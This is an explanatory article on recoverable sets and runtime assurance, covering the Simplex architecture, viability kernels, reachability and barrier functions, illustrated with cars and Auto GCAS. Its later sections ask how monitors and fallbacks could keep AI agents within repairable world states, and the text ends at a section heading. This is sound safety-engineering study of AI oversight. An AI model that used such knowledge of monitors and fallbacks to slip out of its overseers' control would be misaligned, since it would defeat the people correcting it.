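# Recoverable Sets of World States for AI Agents Doing Open-Ended Work

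## What is a recoverable set, and why would an AI agent need one?

In control engineering, a recoverable set is the collection of all states of a system from which a specified means of recovery can still succeed. A car heading for a wall 40 metres away is inside the recoverable set for braking if it is moving at walking pace, but outside it at motorway speed, even though it has not hit anything yet. Engineers work out such sets for cars, aircraft and spacecraft so that a controller that is not fully trusted can run the system inside the set, where a simpler, trusted controller can still rescue it if something goes wrong.

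An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. It is a controller that nobody fully trusts, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The engineers' arrangement might carry over to AI agents if someone could describe the states of the agent's files, services, money and correspondence from which damage is still repairable, and let the agent act freely only in those states.

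### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. The pilot was the main controller, which nobody could verify, and the roll and pull-up was the fallback, a simpler, trusted procedure that takes over when the main controller is no longer fit to act.

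Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller act under a monitor that switches to a verified fallback in time to keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor and fallback work the same way whatever the main controller is, so the safety proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to redo the proof after an upgrade. They also caution that the method should raise confidence in a system, but engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

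The best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, grew out of the problem of upgrading industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the whole plant. In one anecdote, a line manager refused to adopt a research department's improvement to a process because the last code change had taken the process down and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex lets engineers install new software while the plant runs and protects the plant from errors in that software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a machine that deposits thin films from a plasma, a standard step in making semiconductors.

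In 2001 Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" turned the design into a general principle. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrated it with sorting a list, an example he repeated in a later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The example uses a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, in its own virtual machine, and can access the list only through a small verified component that permits nothing but reordering. If a timer runs out before it finishes, or a quick check afterwards finds the list out of order, Bubble Sort does the job, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

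Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct before it takes effect. Sha therefore tests the state a command would produce instead of the command itself. The monitor lets a command through if the resulting state would still lie within the region that the simple controller can stabilise, even if the command may be wrong in other ways. It rejects the command if the state might fall outside that region. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller is new, sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747, with over 25 years of service. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only where the secondary one could keep it stable.

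The monitor needs a recoverable set so that it can check whether the fallback would still work from the next state. Yang, Islam and colleagues, who design Simplex systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, call finding this set a key step in setting the switching condition. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which adapts the design to neural network controllers, defines an action as unrecoverable if it leads, within one time step, to a state where the fallback can no longer guarantee safety. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the controller takes such an action, because switching after the state has left the set is too late.

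Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify for the arrangement to work. The main controller's faults must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the monitor, the fallback must run in time, and the fallback must work correctly under all the faults the design allows for. In the sorting example, separate virtual machines and a timer provide the first two.

### Three sets with different promises

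The state x is everything about a system that matters for what can happen next, and X is the set of all possible states. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. The control u is what the controller chooses at each moment, from a set U determined by physical limits such as the maximum force of the brakes and engine. The disturbance w is any influence the controller does not choose, such as wind or a patch of ice. The dynamics f determine the next state x⁺ from the current state, the control and the disturbance: x⁺ = f(x, u, w).

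Two more sets describe what people want from the system. The failure set F contains the states it must never enter. The target set G contains the states a recovery is meant to reach. A fallback b is a fixed rule that picks a control for each state, u = b(x).

Being outside F now is a weak form of safety, because the system may already be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A wingman at slightly more than 30 metres has broken no rule, but he may be closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision. In 1995, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi divided a plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states that are neither. Their safety margin is the shortest distance from normal operation to a mishap. For systems that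 move in discrete steps, it is the smallest number of hazardous states on the way, and their everyday example is the "push down" position on a child-proof medicine cap. Neither version of the margin takes account of whether the plant can be brought back from the hazardous states, which is what a recoverable set determines.

Three definitions do this in different ways. Write x(t) for the state at time t of a system that starts in x.

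The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one course of action stays out of the failure set for ever:

Viab(F) = { x ∈ X : some control law gives x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0 }

The capture basin contains the states from which the system can reach the target without entering the failure set on the way:

Capt(G, F) = { x ∈ X : some control law and some time T give x(T) ∈ G, and x(t) ∉ F for all t from 0 to T }

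The recoverable region belongs to one particular fallback, and contains the states from which that fallback stays out of the failure set:

Rec(b, F) = { x ∈ X : under u = b(x), x(t) ∉ F for all t ≥ 0 }

Where there are disturbances, the cautious version of each definition demands that the promise hold for every disturbance that the model allows.

The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller within the limits U could achieve, so every recoverable region lies inside it. It requires no target, so an aircraft that circles for ever without hitting anything satisfies the definition. The definition only requires that some safe manoeuvre exist, so a state can lie in the kernel even if the fallback actually on board cannot perform that manoeuvre. For a Simplex monitor, such a state is already lost. Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of a system together with its controller,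 and say it is undefined without one.

Neither the capture basin nor the viability kernel contains the other. For example, a car with no reverse gear faces a wall, and its target is a lay-by 30 metres before the wall. If the car has stopped 20 metres from the wall, it can stay safe forever, so it is in the viability kernel, but it can never reach the lay-by, so it is outside the capture basin. If the target is instead to pass the lay-by at any speed, a car approaching too fast to stop before the wall is in the capture basin but outside the kernel. It will hit the wall after passing the lay-by, but the capture basin only requires it to reach the target without crashing first.

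Engineers close this gap by choosing a target that the fallback can hold, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues call this a backup set. A state passes their test if the fallback, starting from it, reaches the backup set within a fixed time and avoids failure on the way. The test covers only a finite time, but a system that passes can stay safe indefinitely because the fallback can keep it in the backup set. This is the most useful of the definitions for recovery in the ordinary sense, because it specifies who does the recovering, where they must arrive and by when. A NASA study by Crespo, Kenny and colleagues, *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*, estimated a similar set for an aircraft that had left its normal flight conditions. They bounded the states from which a given control strategy could safely fly it back to level wings.

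### A car and a wall

The simplest worked case is a car that drives straight at a wall. Let d be its distance to the wall, v its speed and a the deceleration that its brakes can produce. A car that brakes steadily from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It stops in time if this is no more than d, so the state (d, v) is recoverable when

v² ≤ 2ad

At 40 metres, with brakes that give 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is the square root of 2 × 5 × 40, which is 20 m/s. If the car cannot brake any harder, full braking is the best possible controller here, and the recoverable region of the brakes is the same as the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a car whose maximum acceleration is one unit. They mark three zones: collisions, states from which the car can still stop, and, between them, states in which a crash has not happened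 yet but is inevitable.

If the fallback is instead an automatic system that brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², and the road, car and wall stay the same, it can save the car only from speeds of 14.1 m/s or less. States between 14.1 and 20 m/s are still in the viability kernel, since full braking would save the car, but they are outside this fallback's recoverable region.

Delay shrinks the region too. Suppose that the strong brakes come on half a second after the monitor decides to switch. The car covers a distance of vτ during a delay of τ, so the condition becomes

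vτ + v²/2a ≤ d

and the limit falls to 17.7 m/s. Even this figure assumes that the car holds its speed while it waits. An untrusted controller might be pressing the accelerator during that half second. If it accelerates at 5 m/s² until the brakes take over, the limit falls again.

| Fallback | Highest recoverable speed at 40 m |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², no delay | 20.0 m/s |
| Brakes at 5 m/s², half-second delay at constant speed | 17.7 m/s |
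| Brakes at 5 m/s², half-second delay while accelerating at 5 m/s² | 15.3 m/s |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s², no delay | 14.1 m/s |

A car at 18 m/s is safe under the first fallback in this table but not under the other three, even though the state of the world is the same in every row. Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback and how quickly it acts as much as on the state itself, so we can't call a state recoverable without specifying the fallback.

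Designers do not always take the delay into account. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticize existing methods for designing backup controllers for ignoring the real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Recovery also depends on what the monitor knows about the state. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot whose internal record has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The planner picks a path that looks clear, and by the time the mistake becomes apparent, the delay in execution may leave too little time to stop.

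If an engineer does not know whether the road is dry, she can compute the set with the weaker braking figure and accept 14.1 m/s as the limit. The result is an inner approximation, an estimated set that contains only recoverable states, so its errors are on the cautious side. But an estimated set can be safe yet so small that nobody will work inside it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar concern about excessive caution in the history of Auto GCAS. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From their ratings, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system's requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent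 collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues note that this order proved critical to its acceptance.

### Five ingredients

Every set in the previous pages depends on the same few inputs. Recovery in the strict sense has five, listed below for the car and the F-16.

| Ingredient | Braking car | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Distance to the wall and speed | Height above the terrain, air speed, dive and bank angles |
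| Dynamics | Braking lowers speed, speed uses up distance | A model of how the aircraft flies through the recovery, with a map of the terrain |
| Fallback with known powers | Brakes of known strength and delay | One manoeuvre: roll to level wings, then pull up at 5 g |
| Failure set | Contact with the wall | Contact with the ground, plus a buffer |
| Target set | Standing still before the wall | A course that clears the terrain |

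A viability kernel doesn't need a target, and it is defined over every control within the limits rather than a particular fallback. The other ingredients are necessary. Every state is trivially safe without a failure set, and we can't infer anything about later states from the present one without dynamics.

"Known powers" include resources as well as strength. In a spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues count the remaining fuel as part of the state, because a thruster manoeuvre that was possible an hour ago may not be possible now. The state should include anything the fallback uses up or relies on. The main controller can then leave the recoverable set while still far from failure, by burning fuel the fallback would have needed.

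The safety guarantee also no longer applies if the real system departs far from the modeled dynamics. For systems with a few physical variables, engineers can often supply all five ingredients and compute the set. The several available methods differ mainly in how much computation they need and how cautious the result is.

### From aircraft to agents

Researchers on AI agents have begun to ask for the same kind of protection. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the safety of agents built on language models is a matter of "runtime assurance in dynamic and uncertain environments" and goes beyond filtering what a model writes. They reason that the possible failures of such an agent are open-ended, so nobody can list them all at design time, and testing before release cannot by itself give enough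 assurance for critical uses. This is a position paper, and its guarantees are bounds on probability, whereas Simplex can provide proof in the best case. But both approaches address the same problem, which is that people want to use a controller too complex to verify.

Much of the protection that agents have today checks individual actions. A guard compares the agent's next tool call with a rule and allows or blocks it. Some guards do this well. Bensalem and colleagues report that one of them, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. But a series of individually permitted actions can still lead to a bad state. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the same pattern in conversations, where each reply is acceptable but the exchange as a whole becomes harmful.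 They propose treating the deployed system as a controlled process that must stay inside an admissible region, which is close to Sha's move from testing the command to testing the state it produces. They concede that their framework gives no absolute guarantee, since the state is uncertain and social norms are hard to make operational.

After an action is blocked, the agent must still decide what to do next. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for planning with formal checks, criticises monitors that test each call against a specification because they offer no verified recovery plan when they block one, and because earlier actions may already have left the agent in a state from which it cannot recover. Soteria instead verifies a plan before the agent uses any tool, and draws on that plan for another route when a call fails. This is something like a fallback, but it is narrower than a recoverable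 set, which would also cover states that no planner foresaw.

Halting is the obvious fallback for software, but like any other fallback it has its own recoverable region, and in some states it is the wrong choice. Stopping works well for a car, because a car at rest stays at rest. Hobbs and colleagues observe that many vehicles have no such option, so a fixed-wing aircraft has to fly a holding circle and a spacecraft has to settle into a safe orbit. Agents can have the same problem. Suppose that an agent is moving a shop's customer accounts from an old database to a new one, and a monitor halts it halfway. Some accounts now exist twice and others are incomplete. The shop stays open and orders keep arriving in both databases, which become harder to reconcile every hour.

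In the architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose, an agent may act only within a certified domain of world states. When it leaves that domain, a fallback policy restricts its plan or passes control to a human. The certified domain defines where the agent has permission to work, but whether the person who takes over can still put things right from a given state depends on how much time she has and what she can undo, just as what happens to the car depends on its brakes.

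How far the engineering transfers is unsettled. It transfers fairly directly to machines with a physical body. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes Simplex as the operational foundation for assuring them at runtime, with a verified safe controller backing up the learned one. For agents that act through language and software, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) finds Simplex relevant but non-trivial to apply, because these agents fail through errors of probabilistic reasoning and breaches of protocol, while classical systems fail through hardware faults and explicit logic errors. The paper leaves the adaptation as an open question. Part of the difficulty is that an agent with a mailbox and a payment card has no agreed list of state variables and no map of which states are unsafe.

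## How is the set computed when the state space is bounded?

An engineer can compute a recoverable set if she can list the state variables, put limits on each one, and predict the next state from the present one. The most direct method starts with every state outside the failure set and deletes those from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the viability kernel, a concept the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced in the 1980s. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, replaced continuous motion with discrete steps so that a computer could approximate the kernel. Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Approximation of the viability kernel*, studied how the discrete system's kernel relates to the original system's.

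### Deleting states until nothing changes

The algorithm is short:

1. Start with K₀, the set of all states outside the failure set.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads back into the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, each pass computes

Kₙ₊₁ = { x ∈ Kₙ : f(x, u) ∈ Kₙ for some u ∈ U }

One pass is usually not enough, because deleting a state can leave another with no action that keeps the system within the remaining states. If the number of states is finite, the process must end, since every pass except the last deletes at least one state. The states that remain are the viability kernel.

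Suppose a company keeps a live copy of its data and one backup. The live copy is either good or bad, and the backup is either good or lost, so the system has four states. The system fails when the live copy is bad and the backup is lost. At each step the controller can wait, back up (copy the live data over the backup) or restore (copy the backup over the live data).

| State | Wait | Back up | Restore |
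|---|---|---|---|
| Live good, backup good | No change | No change | No change |
| Live good, backup lost | No change | Both good | No change |
| Live bad, backup good | No change | Failure | Both good |

If nothing can go wrong on its own, the controller can avoid failure from all three of these states by waiting. The first pass therefore deletes nothing, and all three states remain in the set.

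Now suppose that the live copy may become corrupted at the start of any step, before the controller sees it and acts. A state survives a pass only if the controller has a good reply whether or not corruption happens. The first pass deletes the state with a good live copy and no backup, because corruption turns it into the failure state before the controller can act. If both copies are good, corruption leaves a bad live copy and a good backup, and the controller can restore the live copy from the backup. The second pass deletes nothing, so only the two states with a good backup survive.

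The set therefore includes a broken store that has a backup and excludes a store that looks healthy but has no backup. A monitor that checked only whether the live service was working would misclassify both.

The set also depends on the order of events. If the controller always acted before corruption could occur, it could make the missing backup, and three states would again remain in the set. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, call the set a discriminating kernel if the controller sees the disturbance before acting and a leadership kernel if it does not. In the data store, a controller that acts without seeing the disturbance can still stay within the same two states, but it can no longer back up safely, since it might copy corrupt data over the last good copy. A fallback that backs up at every step without checking the data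 has an empty recoverable region, because the first corruption would spread to the backup.

### Inner and outer approximation

Most physical systems have infinitely many states, so engineers lay a grid over the state space and run the algorithm on the grid points. A car that starts at one grid point rarely lands exactly on another, so Saint-Pierre's method counts a move as successful if it lands close enough to a surviving point. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that, because of this tolerance, the result generally includes some points outside the true kernel, though their share falls as the grid gets finer.

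An outer approximation contains the whole kernel and possibly other states. A monitor needs an inner approximation, which contains only states in the kernel, so that its only error is calling in the fallback too early. With an outer approximation, the monitor may let the main controller enter a state from which the fallback cannot recover, and the error goes undetected until the fallback fails. An outer approximation is still useful in design, because any state outside it is certainly unrecoverable.

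Stopping the algorithm too early also gives an outer approximation. After n passes, the remaining states are those from which the controller can avoid failure for n steps, but failure may be unavoidable at step n + 1. Any short lookahead has the same problem. For example, a car 40 metres from a wall at 30 m/s, with brakes that give 5 m/s², needs 90 metres to stop, but it passes a one-second check because it covers only 27.5 metres in the first second of full braking.

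An engineer can get an inner approximation of the kernel more easily by guessing a set and checking it than by finishing the computation. The engineer checks that the set is a viability domain, meaning that from every state in it some action leads back into the set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) relies on the fact that every viability domain lies inside the kernel. A set that passes the check is therefore safe to use, however small it is.

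Liniger and Lygeros modify the grid method so that any error leaves the computed set too small. They work out how far rounding could shift the next state and treat that shift as a disturbance chosen by an opponent. The discriminating kernel of this game is an inner approximation of the original kernel. Its guarantee covers the whole cell around each surviving grid point, which is important because a real car is almost never exactly on a grid point. They tested this on miniature race cars about 10 cm long on a track 37 cm wide. The planning state had four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for the current combination of speeds). On their coarse grid, neighbouring points were 4 cm apart. The table shows the results from simulated runs of 10,000 time steps, or about 23 laps.

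| Set used by the planner | Grid points | Time to compute | Mean lap | Steps off the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.77 s | 10 |
| Standard kernel, coarse grid | 65.5 million | 5 hours | 8.57 s | 0 |
| Standard kernel, fine grid | 157.3 million | 12 hours | 8.39 s | 3 |
| Inner approximation, coarse grid | 65.5 million | 44 hours | 8.60 s | 1 |
| Inner approximation, fine grid | 157.3 million | 110 hours | 8.41 s | 6 |

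Only about 35% of the grid points on the track belonged to the standard kernel. At the others, the car was still on the track but bound to leave it. Ignoring these states made the planner safer and cut its median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about 1.

The inner approximation barely increased lap times, but the simulated cars left the track at least as often with it as with the standard kernel. The counts are too small to rank the controllers, but they show that the guarantee did not fully carry over to the simulated car. The sets came from a simplified four-variable model, while the simulated car had six state variables and a detailed tyre model.

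### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The deletion algorithm gives a yes or no for each state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a number, which also measures how much room is left. It starts with a function h(x) that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the lowest h that the system will pass through if the controller does as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

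V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest h(x(t)) along the way

If V(x) is zero or more, some control keeps the system out of the failure set for the whole period, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) states for the case without disturbances. For the braking car, the value is d − v²/2a. With d = 40 metres, v = 18 m/s and a = 5 m/s², it is 7.6, so the car can stop with 7.6 metres to spare. At 21 m/s it is −4.1, so the car would need another 4.1 metres to stop.

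For most systems nobody can write down such a formula. Instead, a computer starts at the end of the period, where V equals h, and works backwards in time by solving

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, h − V } = 0, where H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction of the state space. The first term describes how V changes over time under the best control and the worst disturbance. The second term keeps V from exceeding the present distance from failure.

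*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) assumes that engineers know the dynamics, that the dynamics are bounded and reasonably smooth, and that the controls and disturbances come from bounded sets. The disturbance may respond at every instant to what the controller is doing, so the guarantee covers the worst case. In the data store, by contrast, the controller saw the corruption first. The method handles nonlinear systems and finds sets of any shape. It also supplies a fallback, since the control that achieves the maximum in H keeps the system safest.

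The drawback of the grid is that its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points in each dimension, two variables need 10,000 cells and four need 100 million. Six need 10¹² cells, and at four bytes per cell a single copy of V takes up four terabytes. A rigid aircraft has twelve variables for its position, orientation and rates of movement, so it would need 10²⁴ cells. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives this growth as the reason the classical method is confined to systems with few dimensions. Bansal and colleagues review ways around it, such as splitting a system into smaller parts or, when the dynamics are linear, calculating the value at one state at a time. Both require the system to have a suitable structure.

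### Lyapunov ellipsoids and control barrier functions

If a trusted fallback already exists, an engineer can settle for a simple shape inside its recoverable region. She looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that always falls while the fallback is in control. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays below that level, so all the states below it form a safe set. When the function is quadratic, this set is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

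In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a mass has displacement s and velocity v, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies an acceleration of −s − v, like a damped spring. The function is

E = 1.2s² + 0.2sv + 1.1v²

Under the fallback, E changes at the rate −0.2s² − 2v², which is negative except when s and v are both zero. The ellipse E ≤ 1 fits inside the square of allowed states and covers about 69% of it. A Simplex monitor then only has to check that E would still be 1 or less after the next command, which takes a few multiplications.

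This method assumes that the fallback brings the system to rest at a known point, and that someone can find a suitable function. For linear systems, ellipsoids remain practical in many dimensions. For polynomial dynamics, Hobbs and colleagues mention automatic searches that need a moderate to high amount of computation. The method is conservative because the region from which the fallback could recover is rarely an ellipsoid, and in complex systems the computed safe set may be much smaller than it could be.

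A control barrier function leaves the main controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as necessary. The safe set is again the set of states where some function h is zero or more. The filter picks the permitted control closest to the one requested, subject to the condition

dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0

Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it is zero and may not fall at all. For the car, the function h = 2ad − v² turns this into a limit on acceleration:

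u ≤ −a + k(2ad − v²)/2v

With k equal to 1 per second, the same brakes and 40 metres to the wall, a car at 10 m/s is unrestricted. At 15 m/s it may accelerate at no more than 0.8 m/s². At 18 m/s it must brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder, and at 20 m/s it must brake fully. Switching to the fallback instead would leave the car unrestricted until the last moment and then brake it fully. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching back and forth can wear out machinery and unsettle passengers.

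The dynamics must be known, and the control must enter them linearly. The control must also affect the barrier function h immediately. The distance to the wall alone can't serve as h, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The harder requirement is that h describe a set the controller can keep the state inside without exceeding its limits. Barrier functions are a good way to enforce a set that someone has already found, but Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large one the key challenge of the method.

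### Checking only the present state

The last method checks only the next state instead of computing the whole set. Before each command takes effect, the monitor simulates the fallback from the state the command would lead to, and allows the command only if the simulated path reaches the backup set safely and in time. The states that would pass this test form a recoverable set.

The method runs one simulation per decision, which takes computation that grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid's does. It also copes well with a changing environment, since engineers only have to update the simulation, not recompute a set. It still needs a backup set that someone has proved safe, though this set can be small, such as the states in which a car is standing still. It also needs an accurate forecast. Hobbs and colleagues warn that prediction gets less reliable as the simulated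 recovery gets longer, and that checking the path only at separate moments could miss a brief violation between them.

The fallback doesn't have to be trustworthy in every case. A complicated planner can propose recovery paths while the monitor checks each one. If the planner fails to find a new path, the system can follow the last one that passed.

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, works this way. It starts the recovery when the predicted path of its roll and pull-up, plus a safety buffer, meets the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, describes it as a software update on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. AFRL explains elsewhere that the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the terrain from a digital database. Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives them less protection.

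The designers also ruled out states in which the manoeuvre might do harm or get in the way, so the aircraft has no automatic fallback in those states. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

The published record is good, though the counts differ. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, including an F-22 whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. AFRL also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The first two counts come from the organisations that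 built the system, and counts of rescues leave out the times it failed to act. The individual cases are more convincing. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over the Nevada test range. The system began the recovery at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete it. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade the system continues.

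### How many dimensions recent methods reach

Since 2017, much of the work on avoiding the grid has used neural networks. A network can represent the value function without storing a number for every cell, and training adjusts it until it roughly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. DeepReach is the best-known tool of this kind. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Their method works in discrete time and does not need accurate slopes of the value function, a weak point of earlier networks. They also trained a controller for small race cars with over 16,000 inputs, but these are sensor readings of the view from the car, and the car itself has far fewer state variables.

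A network's errors can make the set too large or too small, so the set is not guaranteed to be an inner approximation. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) samples states, tests them and adjusts the boundary until the set is safe with a stated probability. *ConDR* (2026) instead trains the network to approach a subsolution of the equation, a function that lies at or below the true value everywhere, so that any state it marks as safe is safe. Its main use is in high-dimensional systems, where there is no grid solution to compare the network with and it is hardest to confirm that training has found a true subsolution.

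Some recent work gives firmer guarantees for a shorter time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes a set that contains every state the system could enter, over a fixed period, from a given range of starting states. If this outer approximation contains no failure states, every starting state in the range is safe for that period, so the range is an inner approximation of the recoverable set. The method handled a swarm of six linked quadrotor drones, with 72 state variables, over 2 seconds divided into 100 steps, and the computation took little longer than for a single drone.

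A ten-joint robot arm was harder than the aircraft swarm, even though it had fewer state variables (40). Its computed sets over one simulated second were noticeably looser, and they tightened only when the method split the starting range into smaller pieces and processed them in parallel. The swarm's six similar aircraft are joined by spring-like forces, while each joint in the arm moves all the joints beyond it. The tightness of a set depends on how the variables interact as well as on how many there are.

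## Which parts of the definition fail when the state is the open world?

For race cars, drones and robot arms, engineers have a list of state variables and a model of how those variables change. An agent might instead run the back office of a small online shop, where it answers customers, issues refunds, orders stock and edits the website, with no end date. To compute a recoverable set for this agent, an engineer would need the same five ingredients as for a car, and would have trouble with every one of them.

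### The state has no agreed list of variables

The shop's files, orders and bank balance are easy to record, but the state also includes what people know. Suppose the agent emails a customer the wrong price. A quick correction may fix the mistake if the customer hasn't opened the email, but not if he has read it and promised the goods to a client of his own. The shop's computers can hold exactly the same data in both cases, because the difference is in what the customer knows and has promised.

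Bensalem and colleagues come closest to a list, describing their certified domain of world states along five dimensions: the physical surroundings, the working sensors, the context (such as the time of day and who is present), the rules on who may authorise what, and the social setting, including privacy. The first three follow established methods for describing where an automated system may operate, and they added the last two. In their worked example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit, and a corridor is dim, so it limits the robot's speed. A schedule can supply the first fact and a light sensor the second. The example has no variable for what the residents have been told or expect.

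A missing variable is hard to notice because a model can perform well without it. Wang and colleagues separate information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can have the same predicted reward but differ in the one variable that determines which action is safe. A model of the shop that tracks orders and payments might forecast revenue very well while leaving out the refund that the owner promised a customer by phone. The agent then could not tell whether a second refund is a mistake.

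### The dynamics include people

In the equation x⁺ = f(x, u, w), the disturbance w includes other people's behaviour. Ramnauth and colleagues model conversations this way. They count an action as admissible if the next state is safe for every disturbance in a set Ξ, which represents whatever users and outside systems might do.

An engineer can choose the disturbance set Ξ for an aircraft because she knows roughly how hard the wind can blow. People's responses are harder to bound. A customer who receives the wrong price might ignore it, order a hundred units, post a screenshot or sue. If Ξ contains everything a person could do, hardly any action is admissible, since even a polite reply could provoke a lawsuit. If Ξ contains only the likely responses, the guarantee no longer holds once someone responds in an unlikely way.

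People also adapt to the agent. Once fraudsters learn that it refunds small amounts without checking, they will send it more small claims. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle an opponent who adapts, but it needs a bounded set of responses and a known rule for how each one changes the state, and the shop has neither. The rule can also change when a bank or software supplier alters its terms.

Bensalem and colleagues make the same objection to shielding, a method that corrects a learned controller's actions so that they obey formal rules. Even probabilistic shielding requires knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, and they argue that the structure of language-model agents' environments violates this assumption.

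Ramnauth and colleagues suggest simulating the people instead. In their example, a user tells a support agent that nobody would care if they disappeared, and the agent kindly suggests some rest. A check of that reply alone might approve it. Simulating a few more turns, with a second model playing the user, might show that the conversation often moves towards a crisis from there. The monitor would then require a different reply. Ramnauth and colleagues offer this as a possible extension of their system and report no test of it. Its reliability would also depend on how well the second model imitates a distressed person.

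### No fallback covers every state

The simple controller in a Boeing 777 can stabilise the aircraft from a wide, known range of states. Simplex transfers well to other fields that have such a controller. *GURU* (2026) places learned agents for engineering and operations above a tier of verified tools, each of which handles one kind of problem. These tools include a solver, a propagator (a program that calculates a trajectory forward in time) and an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft.

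Nobody knows of a simple recovery procedure that would work from any state of an office, a codebase or a market. The shop has several partial ones, such as restoring the database, refunding a customer or phoning a supplier. If each procedure repairs only one part of the state, the whole is recoverable only when every damaged part can be repaired by its own procedure and the repairs don't interfere with each other. For instance, restoring last night's database deletes the record of this morning's refunds, so the shop no longer knows whom it has paid. And if one employee has to do all the repairs, there may be enough time for any one of them but not for all.

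Most proposals for agents use a handover as the fallback. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, list reduced autonomy, restricted operating regions, requests for human help and a switch to conservative rule-based control, but they do not specify the states from which each would succeed.

A second language model used as a fallback can attempt any repair, but it may fail for the same reasons as the first. *GURU* cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs.

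### The failure set is incomplete and the target set is missing

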